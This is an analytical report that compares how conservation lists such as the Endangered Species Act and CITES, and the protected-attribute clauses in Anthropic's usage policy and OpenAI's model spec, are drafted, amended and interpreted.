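# How lists of protected categories in AI policies are updated, and what conservation law can teach about it

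## Protected lists in conservation law and in AI policy

An enumerated list names, one by one, the things a rule protects. Each item on the list is an entry. Governments and companies write such lists because a general aim is hard to apply. A customs officer who opens a crate of live lizards cannot tell from the aim "prevent extinction" whether they are protected, but can identify them and look them up on a list of protected species. A ban on discrimination is also hard to apply until someone names the traits, such as religion or disability, that nobody may use as grounds for treating people worse. Entries make a rule checkable, but somebody has to choose them, and whatever is left off may get no protection.

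The US Congress first provided for a national list of endangered animals in 1966, and people have fought over what belongs on such lists ever since. Much later, AI companies wrote rules that single out certain human traits for protection, along with children, animals and, in Anthropic's case, the company's own AI models. These lists also need additions and corrections. The analogy between the two kinds of list is this report's own, and it fails in some places.

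### Three conservation lists

Two federal agencies administer the US Endangered Species Act of 1973 (ESA). The Fish and Wildlife Service handles land and freshwater species, and the National Marine Fisheries Service handles most marine species and fish such as salmon that migrate between river and sea. The Fish and Wildlife Service's *About the Endangered Species Act* defines a species as "endangered" if it is in danger of dying out everywhere it lives or in a significant part of its range, and "threatened" if it is likely to become endangered within the foreseeable future. Any plant or animal is eligible except pest insects. An entry can also cover just a subspecies, a variety or, for vertebrates, a distinct population. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, put the number of protected plants and animals at 1,682 in January 2026, probably counting only US species. Ballotpedia's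 *Listed species* gives 1,593 US species and 673 foreign ones for August 2016, so the full list must include well over 2,000. Adding an entry, known as listing, has direct legal force. Nobody may "take" an endangered animal (roughly, kill, harm or capture it) without a permit, and no federal agency may authorize, fund or carry out a project that would jeopardize a listed species.

CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora, restricts cross-border trade in the species named in its three appendices. Its 185 parties, including the European Union, vote on changes to Appendices I and II at a conference every two or three years. Appendix I is for species threatened with extinction, such as all eight pangolins, and commercial trade in them is generally illegal. Appendix II allows trade under permit if it does not endanger the species' survival. Appendix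 III holds species for which a single country has asked the others for help. *The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, gives totals for January 2026 of about 6,610 animal species and 34,310 plant species, some 97% of them in Appendix II. The treaty binds its parties but has no enforcement arm, so each party has to pass and enforce its own legislation, which in the United States is the Endangered Species Act. A party can also opt out of a single entry by filing a "reservation". Japan had 32 reservations in May 2025, all for marine species.

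The IUCN Red List has no legal force of its own. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), a membership body of governments and private organizations, publishes it as a scientific catalogue of extinction risk. It is much longer than the other two lists because it also includes species that are doing fine. IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025) gives a total of 172,620 species, of which 48,646 (28%) were threatened with extinction. The website Artensterben reported 175,909 assessed species after the July 2026 update, and BGCI's *Over 50,000 trees published on the IUCN Red List* (2026) covers a second update that year, so these figures are probably a little low by now. Each species has a grade, which can improve or worsen. In July 2026 the IUCN lowered its risk rating for the numbat, a small Australian marsupial, after long conservation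 work, while the desert rain frog's situation had worsened. Since nothing follows automatically from a grade, the assessors can report that a species is in trouble without having to decide what loggers or fishing fleets must give up.

### Usage policies and model specifications

AI companies keep their lists in two kinds of document, usage policies and model specifications. A usage policy sets rules for what people may do with a company's products. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, from a person chatting with its model Claude to a business that builds software on it. One clause forbids discriminatory practices based on protected human traits, or "protected attributes", and names eight of them. A model specification, or model spec, describes how a company's AI models should behave. OpenAI published its first one in 2024. *Inside our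 approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI's spec covers the model and not the whole product, and that usage policies complement it.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a leaflet urging landlords to turn away tenants of a certain religion. The user has broken the usage policy, and the company may act against the account. The model spec covers how the model should reply. A novelist who wants a speech for a bigoted landlord may be breaking no usage rule, but the model still needs some guidance on how to write it.

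Rules in a model spec also differ in rank. OpenAI separates hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which they can. For example, OpenAI says the model should generally comply when a user asks it to "roast" them (insult them for fun), because the spec's policy against abuse ranks below the user's request. A trait or group listed under a default therefore has weaker protection than one listed under a hard rule, much as a species in Appendix II has weaker protection than one in Appendix I.

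Neither document changes a model's behavior by being published. The text has to travel through training, through filters or through action against accounts.

Training is the main way a model spec takes effect. OpenAI trains its models to follow the spec and then tests them against it, partly with Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios meant to cover as many of the spec's assertions as possible. OpenAI acknowledges that the result is imperfect. Training may lag behind the latest text or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it, and it can't cover every situation in real use. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

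Usage policies rely more on filters and account enforcement. Anthropic runs safeguards that can block or limit an output as the model produces it, and it tells users that a block is not proof of wrongdoing. Its Safeguards Team also monitors use of the products, and if it suspects a violation, it may warn the user or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access.

These routes work at different speeds. If a company adds a trait to both documents, staff who review accounts can apply the new wording the same day, but a filter built around the old wording may need rebuilding first. The model keeps its learned behavior until the company trains it further, though it may already treat people with the new trait decently because of what it learned from other material. OpenAI says it usually writes its spec to describe behavior zero to three months ahead of the present. In AI, part of the listing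 lag, the time between having good reason to protect something and the protection taking effect, therefore comes after the text has changed.

### What a listing institution needs

Anyone who keeps a protected list has to settle the same few things. They have to choose its wording, including whether the list is open, which means it gives examples and leaves room for others, or closed, which means it covers only what it names. They need an evidence standard that sets what someone must show, and how firmly, before an entry is added or removed. They also need a way for people to make proposals, a body that decides on them, and rules on timing, since a proposal that nobody has to answer can sit for years. Finally, someone has to review old entries, or the list will fill up with mistakes and with things that no longer need protecting.

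Under the ESA, any person may file a petition, a formal request from outside the deciding body, to list a species, delist it or move it between categories, as the Congressional Research Service notes in an overview of the states' role. The agencies then judge a listing petition by analyzing five factors that may threaten the species. They face statutory deadlines, and according to Ballotpedia's *Endangered Species Act litigation*, a petitioner who gets no response within 90 days can sue. Under CITES, by contrast, only a party can propose a change to the appendices, and a change to Appendix I or II needs the support of two-thirds of the parties voting.

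AI companies have some of these parts and lack others. Anyone who works at OpenAI can comment on the model spec or propose a change to it, and a broad group from across the company approves the final updates. The public can also send feedback, and OpenAI says that it has made many changes as a result. It lists the usual triggers for an update as public feedback, problems found inside the company, changes in its safety policies, and new capabilities or products. These triggers aren't an evidence standard, because they don't specify how much feedback, or what sort of problem, would be enough to add an entry. Anthropic commits to updating its usage policy as its technology and the associated risks evolve, but this commitment has no review date. It also gives an email address for reporting biased or harmful outputs, but complaining about what a model wrote is different from petitioning to change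 the list.

### Where the comparison fails

The ESA list is public law, and people can enforce it in court. Under the Act, "any person may commence a civil suit", which the U.S. Supreme Court called an authorization of remarkable breadth in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The plaintiffs in that case were ranchers and irrigation districts who wanted less protection for fish, so the right to sue isn't limited to conservationists. An AI company's list is the company's own document, and nobody outside the company has a comparable right to make it add an entry. Where discrimination law covers a trait, a victim may have a claim under that law, but the claim doesn't come from the company's list.

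Conservation law allows exemptions too. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, a federal committee voted in March 2026 to exempt oil and gas drilling in the Gulf of Mexico from the Endangered Species Act's restrictions, under a defense provision that nobody had used before. Anthropic can also make exceptions, by agreeing to different use restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. The drilling exemption came from a recorded vote and now faces a legal challenge, but the public may never learn of an exemption in a private contract.

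Conservation lists and AI policy lists also rely on different kinds of evidence. Biologists can count a population, map its range and estimate how fast it breeds, and the parties to CITES use criteria like these. Such measurements can't show that a trait deserves protection. Surveys and court records can establish how often and how badly people suffer for their caste, for example, and that evidence ought to matter. But whether the treatment is wrong, and whether an AI company should refuse to assist with it, are moral questions. OpenAI acknowledges this about model behavior in general, writing that intelligence alone can't settle which tradeoffs to make between values.

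Conservation has moral questions of its own, but the ESA keeps many of them out of the listing decision. Congress has already decided that species are worth saving (and that pest insects are not), so the agencies mostly assess risk when they decide whether to list a species. The Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations for Implementation of the Endangered Species Act Since FY2017* (2026) describes listing as a process currently based solely on science, with economic costs considered at other points, such as the designation of critical habitat. The separation isn't perfect, because the agencies must still judge how far ahead is "foreseeable" and who should get the benefit of the doubt when the data are poor. A bill described in the House Committee on Natural Resources' *ESA Amendments Act of 2025* (2026) would define "foreseeable" and bar the agencies from relying on precautionary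 assumptions in a species' favor. Still, an official at the Fish and Wildlife Service rarely has to argue that extinction is bad, while someone who proposes a new protected attribute has to make both the moral and the factual case.

Companies can also change their lists much faster. Changing the ESA's text takes an act of Congress, and the committee's bill, reported in March 2026, would have to pass both chambers and go to the president. Agencies can change a good deal by regulation without Congress. In July 2026, as the Department of the Interior announced in *Trump Administration Finalizes Endangered Species Act Regulation Reform* (2026), the Fish and Wildlife Service dropped a default that had given threatened species the same protections as endangered ones, but even that took a formal rulemaking. A species that missed out at the 2025 CITES conference in Uzbekistan will normally have to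 wait for the next one, in Panama in 2028. An AI company can rewrite its list in a day, which helps when a new kind of abuse appears but also means it can delete an entry just as quickly.

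## What AI companies' lists protect, and how the wording has changed

Anthropic has edited its list of protected attributes at least twice since 2023, both times as part of a larger revision of its usage policy. The company keeps old versions online and links to them, so readers can trace the changes. The edits were small, but together they replaced a list of six examples and a catch-all with a list of eight named traits and no catch-all.

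### Four versions of one clause

The last link leads to Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), which took effect on September 15, 2023. It barred users from encouraging hate speech or discriminatory practices that could harm people because of their protected attributes. It gave six examples after the words "such as": race, ethnicity, religion, nationality, gender and sexual orientation. It then added a catch-all, "or any other identifying trait".

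In June 2024 Anthropic kept the six traits and the catch-all but rewrote the sentence around them. It dropped the condition that the discrimination "could cause harm", so promoting a discriminatory practice was now enough to break the rule. It also moved hate to a neighboring clause on extremism and terrorism that names no traits. Since then the list has applied only to discrimination, and readers have had to interpret "hateful behavior" without one.

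The next edit replaced "nationality" with "national origin". The new wording appears in *Prohibition on Incitement of Violence and Hateful Behavior*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives company policies. ConductAtlas captured the clause on March 6, 2026, when the version of September 15, 2025 was in force. The clause still included "such as" and the catch-all, and it did not list caste or disability. The edit most likely dates from September 2025, because Anthropic dated its previous "refresh" to about a year earlier when it announced the 2026 version.

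Anthropic published the current version on October 8, 2026, and it took effect on November 12. In this clause, Anthropic added caste and disability, removed the catch-all, replaced "such as" with "including", and changed "promote" to "engage in or promote". Adding "engage in" may matter as much as adding the new traits. Under the old wording, a letting agency that quietly used Claude to screen out applicants of one religion could have argued that it wasn't promoting anything, but that argument no longer works.

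| In force from | What users may not do | Traits named | How the list opens and ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 15, 2023 | Encourage hate speech or discriminatory practices that could cause harm | Race, ethnicity, religion, nationality, gender, sexual orientation | "such as"; ends with a catch-all |
| June 6, 2024 | Promote discriminatory practices or behaviors | The same six | "such as"; ends with a catch-all |
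| September 15, 2025 | Promote discriminatory practices or behaviors | The same, but with national origin in place of nationality | "such as"; ends with a catch-all |
| November 12, 2026 | Engage in or promote discriminatory practices or behaviors | Race, ethnicity, religion, national origin, gender, sexual orientation, caste, disability | "including"; no catch-all |

Anthropic's swap of "nationality" for "national origin" looks like the kind of correction that conservation lists need whenever taxonomists rename an animal. Some of those corrections change only the label, but others change what the entry covers, such as when biologists decide that one species is really two. Anthropic's edit may be of the second kind, because nationality usually means citizenship, while national origin means the country that a person or their ancestors came from.

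In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the US Supreme Court held that a ban on national-origin discrimination in employment didn't stop a company from refusing to hire non-citizens. On that reading, Anthropic's 2025 change removed the entry that covered someone whom a landlord turns away for holding a foreign passport. The catch-all could still have covered them for another fourteen months, until Anthropic removed that too. The 2025 change also gave an American whose parents came from Iran a clearer entry, though "ethnicity" probably covered most such cases already.

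### What reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) attributes that year's revision to user feedback, product changes, regulatory developments and enforcement priorities. It summarizes "some of the changes" under four headings: cybersecurity and the use of AI agents, political content, law enforcement, and high-risk uses aimed at consumers. It does not mention the discrimination clause.

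Anthropic explained other edits in the same revision. It said it was loosening its ban on campaign and lobbying content because users had said the ban interfered with policy research, civic education and political writing. It also said the new wording on law enforcement was clearer but did not change which uses were permitted or prohibited. A similar sentence about "national origin" would have made clear whether the company meant to stop protecting people on the basis of citizenship or was only adopting the more familiar legal term.

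Anthropic opens its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) with the general explanation that most of the updates clarify existing rules. The overview mentions influence operations, weapons, surveillance, high-risk uses in areas such as health and finance, physical actions by machines Claude controls, and abusive behavior toward Anthropic's own models, but not the trait list. Anthropic does explain there why it rewrote its rules on deception, which had been scattered across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation.

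The word "most" makes the trait list hard to interpret. If the edit only clarified the list, then the catch-all already protected caste and disability before November 2026, and traits that Anthropic still doesn't name, such as age, should also be protected now. If the edit changed the rule, then caste and disability may have gained protection on the same day that age lost it. The general explanation and the word "including" fit both readings.

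There is a reasonable case for dropping the catch-all, because "any other identifying trait" has no obvious boundary. Read literally, it covers a person's job, football club or smoking habit, but the rule wasn't meant to stop a landlord from preferring non-smokers. Staff who review accounts would have to decide each time which unnamed traits counted, and two reviewers might decide differently. But the catch-all also protected people the drafters hadn't thought of. It may have mattered a great deal for disabled people, because nothing else in the clause covered disability for more than three years.

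Outside monitors can miss such edits. ConductAtlas detected the 2026 revision and published a short account of it. The account reports the policy's division into three categories, new provisions on weapons, a verification program for security researchers, and that Anthropic may warn a user before limiting access. It doesn't mention caste, disability or the catch-all, so a reader who relied on it would miss the change in who is protected. It also presents the ban on weapons development as new, although Anthropic had already told users in 2023 not to design weapons.

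The US Endangered Species Act addresses this problem by requiring each of the two responsible agencies, when it adds a species, to publish a summary of the data behind the decision and show how the data relate to the rule. The official list of animals also has a column that cites the rule behind each entry, so a rancher can look up why a particular toad is protected. Anthropic's list has no such column. The agencies give reasons partly because a court may review their decisions, and a company faces no comparable pressure. Still, explaining each added or deleted trait in a line or two would take very little work.

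### Several lists in one document

The current policy has other protected lists besides the one in the discrimination clause. Anthropic also names traits in a clause on biometric categorization, which means sorting people by their faces, voices or other bodily data to infer something about them. It names others in clauses on exploiting people and on body shaming. Children have their own section, and the policy defines a child as anyone under 18, whatever the local law, a definition the 2024 version lacked. Animals appear in the bans on facilitating violence and on glorifying cruelty.

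The table shows who and what the policy of November 2026 names, clause by clause.

| Trait or being | Discrimination | Biometric inference | Exploitation | Other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Named | Named | – | – |
| Ethnicity | Named | – | – | – |
| Religion | Named | Named, with philosophical beliefs | – | – |
| National origin | Named | – | – | – |
| Gender | Named | – | – | – |
| Sexual orientation | Named | Named, with sex life | – | – |
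| Caste | Named | – | – | – |
| Disability | Named | – | Named | – |
| Age | – | – | Named | Separate section for children |
| Social or economic situation | – | – | Named | – |
| Political opinions | – | Named | – | – |
| Trade union membership | – | Named | – | – |
| Body size or shape | – | – | – | Shaming and ranking |
| Animals | – | – | – | Violence; glorifying cruelty |
| Anthropic's models | – | – | – | Sustained and needless cruelty |

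No human trait appears in all three of the main columns. Age is the oddest case. A clause that names age bars a lender from using Claude to talk a confused 80-year-old into a ruinous loan, but no clause that names age bars an employer from using it to reject every applicant over 60.

The employer may well break another rule, because Anthropic also forbids using its products to violate applicable law, and many countries outlaw age discrimination at work. But that rule only helps where local law protects the applicant, and US federal law on age discrimination in employment covers only workers aged 40 and over. An applicant rejected for being 25 would be protected only if a state law or Anthropic's own list covered them.

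In June 2024, Anthropic named both disability and age in its exploitation clause, but neither in its discrimination clause. Twenty-nine months later, it added disability to the discrimination list but not age. It may have left age out because people often treat each other differently by age, mostly without malice, as with school entry, pensions and cheaper cinema tickets. Anthropic also has separate rules for products that serve minors. But the clause forbids "discriminatory" practices, and few people would call a child's reduced bus fare discriminatory. If Anthropic was worried about banning harmless distinctions, a short exception would be a better solution than leaving age out.

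Political opinions and union membership are in a similar position. The policy forbids using Claude to infer from someone's face that they belong to a trade union, but the discrimination clause doesn't name union membership. If a manager already knows who the members are and wants help writing a hiring rule to exclude them, whether the policy forbids the request depends on the general ban on illegal activity or on the judgment of whoever reads the clause.

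Since 2024, the exploitation clause has become broader, while the discrimination list has lost its catch-all. The 2024 exploitation clause covered abusive practices that exploit people "due to" their age, disability or social or economic situation. The current clause covers practices that exploit individuals, "including based on" those characteristics, which are now only examples, so the clause covers everyone.

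In 2024, Anthropic gave four examples of critical infrastructure: power grids, water treatment, telecommunications and air traffic control. It has since added medical devices and emergency services, and broadened air traffic control to transportation systems, which makes six. The list still opens with "such as". A lawyer could argue that Anthropic deliberately used "including" for people and "such as" for infrastructure, but different people may have drafted the two clauses and nobody compared them.

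The policy's list of private information has barely changed since 2024. It covers non-public contact details, health data, biometric and neural data, and confidential or proprietary data. The policy therefore protects health as information, but its discrimination clause doesn't name health as a trait. The clause may cover someone with HIV as disabled, as US law often does, or it may not cover discrimination over HIV at all.

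### Where the wording comes from

The laws that the lists resemble explain much of this disagreement. The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act in March 2024, three months before Anthropic's second version took effect. The Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", and Anthropic's exploitation clause uses the same phrase. The Act also bans certain systems that infer sensitive traits from biometric data, and Anthropic's biometric clause lists the same traits in the same order. The resemblance has grown since then. In 2024 Anthropic banned all systems that infer people's emotions, but the current version makes an exception for medical or safety reasons, as the Act does.

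The biometric list goes back further, to European data protection law, which gives extra protection to information that could endanger people if others got hold of it. That law covers union membership and political opinions because governments and employers have used such information to blacklist and arrest people. Anti-discrimination law instead covers traits that an employer or landlord should ignore when choosing between people. The two kinds of law overlap on race, religion and sexual orientation, and so do Anthropic's two lists.

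The discrimination clause looks more American. "National origin" is the phrase in the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, whose ban on employment discrimination also covers race, color, religion and sex. But Anthropic's list leaves out color, which "race" and "ethnicity" may cover, and has "gender" where the statute has "sex". It also omits age and genetic information, which other federal employment laws protect. It includes caste, which federal employment law doesn't name, though India's constitution does and Seattle added it to its own anti-discrimination law in 2023. Caste is a sensible addition for a product used in many countries, but its inclusion means that following US federal law can't be the whole explanation for the list.

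Companies benefit from borrowing legal categories. Courts have spent decades working out what "national origin" covers, and a drafter who uses the phrase can rely on some of that work. Legislatures have also argued in public about which traits to protect, so a company that copies their lists has fewer moral choices of its own to defend. Conservation lists often rely on other lists in a similar way, as when a government uses the IUCN's assessments of extinction risk in its own listing decisions.

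However, a usage policy can leave out much of what a statute says about a trait. Anti-discrimination laws usually say where they apply, such as in hiring, housing or schools, and they include exceptions, for example for a church that wants a priest of its own faith. Anthropic's clause lists the traits without the settings or the exceptions, so someone has to supply these later, whether in a filter, in training or in a decision about an account. The table also shows an effect of borrowing from several laws at once. Each list is reasonable for its original purpose, but nobody seems to have checked the lists against one another.

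### OpenAI's protected groups

By contrast, the February 2025 version of OpenAI's model spec had a rule headed "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups", according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The heading names no traits. The difference from Anthropic's clause comes partly from the type of document. A usage policy has good reason to name traits, because users who might lose their accounts need to know in advance what is forbidden. A model can apply the phrase "protected groups" without a list because it has learned from text what people usually mean by it, though nobody can check beforehand exactly where it will draw the line.

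"Protected groups" and "protected attributes" can also lead to different results. An attribute such as religion applies to everyone, so a ban on religious discrimination protects Catholics, Muslims and atheists alike. "Protected groups" refers to particular sets of people, and a reader may take it to mean only minorities. A joke that demeans men, or members of a country's majority religion, clearly involves a protected attribute, but people will disagree about whether it targets a protected group.

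Species lists work like lists of groups, in that an entry for the pangolin protects only pangolins. This limits comparisons between the lengths of species lists and Anthropic's list. Every person falls under several of Anthropic's eight entries, while the CITES appendices leave out most species despite having tens of thousands of entries.

OpenAI has since reorganized the document around five values, including harm minimization and faithfulness to human intent. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents this version, dated October 29, 2026, and has a part on new and retired sections, so readers get at least some account of what was added and removed. But OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, that it wouldn't write a post for each update, and it pointed readers to the spec's own website.

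So outsiders have to compare versions themselves here too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, used a marked-up comparison of the old and new texts. He found that OpenAI had moved or reworded many passages, often piecemeal, and judged most of the line edits to be improvements. Overall, he considered the new spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so the model learns little from them about hard cases. If a rule refers to protected groups without naming the traits, the model has to rely largely on the examples to work out which traits are covered. It learns almost nothing about caste from an example about a racial slur, and it might learn more from a few well-chosen borderline cases than from another eight traits.

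## What a list entry covers and what follows from being listed

Whoever writes a protected list has to decide how much each entry covers, what happens to things no entry names, and what the entry stops people from doing. A government or a company can remove much of an entry's protection without changing the list, as the US government did twice in July 2026. Readers tend to look only at the names, so they can miss these changes.

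### How much one entry covers

US agencies can list a single population of a vertebrate species if it meets two conditions set by a 1996 policy. It must be significant to the species as a whole, and it must be discrete, meaning markedly separate from other populations of the species or divided from them by an international border. The salmon-eating killer whales that spend part of the year off Washington state met both conditions and have had their own entry since 2005, while the seal-hunting killer whales in the same waters have no entry.

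Narrow entries let the agencies protect the animals at risk without also protecting the rest. Most entries in AI policies are much broader. "Religion" covers every faith in every country, and a company that wanted to protect only persecuted believers would have to identify them in each place.

People still dispute whether a narrow trait needs its own entry when a broader one might already cover it. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill to add caste to the state's civil rights law, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because, he said, existing categories such as ancestry already covered caste. A separate entry helps a reviewer who has never come across caste discrimination. But it also makes "ethnicity" look narrower, and people may doubt whether that category covers unlisted traits such as clan or tribe.

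A narrow entry is also hard to enforce when it excludes things that look like what it covers. The parties to CITES therefore list look-alikes, species that may not be in danger themselves but that inspectors can't tell from those that are. In 2022 they added the whole requiem shark family, more than fifty species, to Appendix II. Nineteen were listed because they were declining, and the rest because customs officers can't tell the species apart by their dried fins.

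The ESA has a similar provision. The agencies may treat an unlisted species as listed if enforcement staff would have real difficulty telling it apart from a listed one, the confusion adds to the threat to the listed species, and treating it as listed would substantially help enforcement. The American alligator recovered decades ago but stays on the list because its hide resembles those of rarer crocodilians.

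Protected categories have look-alikes too. A landlord who can't ask Claude to reject Catholics could ask it to reject applicants with certain surnames, schools or postcodes, which in Belfast would exclude mostly the same people. Dialect can stand in for race or class. A company could list these proxies, as the CITES parties did with look-alike species, but that would block many honest requests, such as a delivery firm's request to set charges by postcode. Proxies also vary by place, whereas a shark's fin looks the same in every port. A postcode can indicate religion in Belfast but may not in Lyon, so a worldwide list would restrict proxies in places where they are harmless and still miss local ones.

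Under US employment law, a requirement can be unlawful because of its effects. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer couldn't require a diploma or test scores that shut out far more Black applicants than white ones, unless the requirement was related to the job. Anthropic forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected attributes, which covers a landlord who picks postcodes to exclude Catholics but may not cover one who picks them to reduce late rent and excludes Catholics unintentionally. Adding a sentence about proxies, such as postcodes that stand in for religion, would probably settle more cases than adding several new attributes to the list.

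### Traits that nobody named

Lawyers have an old rule that naming some things in a list excludes the others. A hotel that admits "dogs and cats" probably doesn't admit ponies. The Endangered Species Act (ESA) list works this way. Shooting an unlisted animal isn't a crime under the Act, even if the species is as likely to go extinct as a listed one, until an agency adds it. A closed list lets people know in advance what is prohibited, which matters when the penalty is a fine or prison.

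The same reasoning can apply across sections of a document. One section of the ESA bars federal agencies from destroying habitat that the government has designated as critical. In the Federal Register's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Rescinding the Definition of “Harm”* (2026), the two agencies that run the Act adopted an argument from Justice Antonin Scalia's 1995 dissent. Scalia argued that because Congress had expressly banned habitat destruction in that section, nobody should read an unstated habitat ban into a different section that applies to private citizens.

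This argument would work against older job applicants. Anthropic named age in its exploitation clause, so a reader who followed Scalia would conclude that the company left age out of the discrimination clause on purpose.

In ordinary English, "including" introduces examples, which suggests that the list is incomplete. The Supreme Court read the word this way in *Federal Land Bank v. Bismarck Lumber* (1941), as illustrating a general principle and not as giving a complete definition. "Such as" also introduces examples, but it suggests slightly more strongly that the unnamed things resemble the named ones. Anthropic's switch from one to the other in November 2026 therefore changed little by itself. A drafter who wants a closed list can write "namely" or "limited to".

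Deleting the catch-all probably mattered more, because anyone who compares the versions may infer that Anthropic meant to narrow the clause. The deletion may also have been unnecessary. Courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind as those listed, so "any other identifying trait" would have covered traits like race and religion but not support for a football club.

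If the list is open, someone still has to decide what else it covers, and Canadian courts have developed a test for this. Section 15 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms guarantees equality without discrimination and "in particular" without discrimination based on race, national or ethnic origin, color, religion, sex, age, or mental or physical disability. The courts extend this list to "analogous grounds", which the Supreme Court of Canada described in *Corbiere v. Canada* (1999) as characteristics that a person can't change, or can't change without unacceptable harm to their identity.

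The court had already accepted citizenship in 1989, in a case about a British lawyer barred from practicing in British Columbia. It accepted sexual orientation and marital status in 1995. It has also rejected claims, such as a marijuana activist's argument in *R. v. Malmo-Levine* (2003) for protection of "substance orientation". The court answered that a taste for marijuana isn't a personal characteristic of the relevant kind. The same reasoning would defeat a claim against the landlord who prefers non-smokers.

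Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights has a more open list. It forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of the Convention's rights "on any ground such as" sex, race, religion and several others, and the list ends with "or other status". The European Court of Human Rights has interpreted those last words broadly. It accepted HIV infection as a status in *Kiyutin v. Russia* (2011). In *Clift v. the United Kingdom* (2010), it accepted the length of a prisoner's sentence, rejecting the British government's view that a status had to be innate.

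The European court can accept a wide range of traits as statuses because unequal treatment breaches Article 14 only if it lacks an objective and reasonable justification. It can therefore accept age as a status and still allow cheaper bus fares for children. Canadian judges screen out more claims at the start, when they decide whether a trait qualifies for protection.

Either approach would add age and citizenship to Anthropic's clause. The European one would very likely also add HIV status, even where it isn't a disability, and trade union membership, since the Strasbourg court found discrimination against union members in *Danilenkov v. Russia* (2009). Canada's test is less likely to cover union members because they can leave their union, though they might argue that nobody should have to leave a union to avoid discrimination.

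The phrase "protected attributes" could also include age. If "protected" means protected by law, age counts wherever a statute covers it. But the 25-year-old applicant's protection would then depend on local law again, which seems odd for a policy that Anthropic applies worldwide.

An open list can also grow more slowly than its wording suggests. Section 15 took effect in 1985, and gay Canadians waited ten years for the Supreme Court to recognize sexual orientation. After *Corbiere*, the court recognized no new ground for at least two decades. Still, Canadian claimants know what they have to show to get a new ground recognized. A company could get most of that benefit by adding one sentence to its list explaining what an unnamed trait must have in common with the named ones.

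### What an entry forbids

Congress defined "take", the act that the ESA forbids, with ten verbs: harass, harm, pursue, hunt, shoot, wound, kill, trap, capture and collect. For half a century, people have fought mainly over "harm". In 1975 the Fish and Wildlife Service decided that harm included significant damage to an animal's environment. In 1981 the agency narrowed the definition to acts that actually kill or injure wildlife, which could still include habitat damage that seriously impaired breeding, feeding or sheltering. A logging company could therefore break the law without touching a listed owl if it felled trees the owl needed.

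The Supreme Court upheld that definition in *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995). It relied on *Chevron* deference, a doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute even if they would have read it differently. The court abandoned the doctrine in 2024. In July 2026 the two agencies rescinded the definition without replacing it. They now agree with Scalia, they explain in the Federal Register, that a word in a list takes its meaning from the words around it. They reason that the other nine verbs describe things people do to particular animals on purpose, so "harm" should be read the same way.

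The new rule left the list of species unchanged. The Department of the Interior (2026) stressed in its announcement that the Act's protections remained in place. *Trump administration rolls back a key protection for imperiled wildlife* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the rule allows drilling, mining and logging in important habitat as long as the animals themselves aren't killed or injured.

Instructions to staff went further. In a memo on September 14, the day the rule took effect, the head of the Fish and Wildlife Service wrote that injuring an animal, however seriously, is not a take unless the person directly intended to harm it (Fortozo, 2026, *DOJ defends rule rescinding 'harm' definition*). On that view, a developer who drains a wetland to build houses hasn't taken the toads that die in it.

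The law still protects against some habitat damage. The law firm O'Melveny, in *Trump Administration Rescinds the Regulatory Definition of "Harm"* (2026), notes that deliberately destroying habitat to take an animal would still be illegal on Scalia's reading, and that the separate definition of "harass" remains. The ban on destroying critical habitat also still applies to federal projects.

Ranchers' groups had long complained that the old definition burdened ordinary work such as managing grazing and repairing fences. Environmental groups and a coalition of 21 attorneys general have sued, arguing that habitat loss is a major cause of extinction and that the change defeats the purpose of the Act. Fortozo reported that the Justice Department asked for summary judgment in four of the cases on October 7. The legal question is fair, because "harm" is an odd word to list with verbs like "shoot"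 and "trap". But Congress also listed "wound" and "kill" separately, so if "harm" covers only deliberate attacks on an animal, it is hard to see what it adds.

The other July change ended the default that protected threatened species much like endangered ones, so a new threatened listing no longer brings those protections automatically. The Fish and Wildlife Service had applied that default since the 1970s, except from 2019 to 2024. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *FWS Resurrects ESA Rules on Threatened Species Protections and Critical Habitat Exclusions* (2026), a species listed or reclassified as threatened after August 20, 2026 gets protection against take only if the agency writes a rule for that species. The agency plans to issue each rule with the listing but has no deadline for doing so. Species already on the list keep their current protections unless the agency changes them species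 by species.

A newly threatened species could therefore be on the list while private citizens remain free to kill it. The listing would still prohibit federal agencies from jeopardizing it. ABC News' *US cancels automatic protections for imperiled animals as critics warn of extinctions* (2026) reports that about 30 species are currently proposed as threatened, including the monarch butterfly and the alligator snapping turtle.

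A serious argument for the change comes from Jonathan Wood of the Property and Environment Research Center, which sued over the old default. He told the Associated Press that landowners had little reason to help a species recover if they faced the same restrictions after it improved from endangered to threatened. A tailored rule can reward them for helping. Listing itself still depends on a scientific test that excludes economic costs, but Beveridge & Diamond point out that the agency must now consider those costs when it decides what protection a threatened species gets.

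AI companies can narrow the conduct they ban, or ban it only when it is intentional, with less effort than the Fish and Wildlife Service. Anthropic bans "hateful behavior" without defining it. If the company told its reviewers to count only slurs and threats, a polite essay arguing that one caste is naturally dishonest might become acceptable without any change to the published policy. Reviewers could also apply the Service's test of intention, which would excuse a landlord whose postcode rule unintentionally excludes Catholics.

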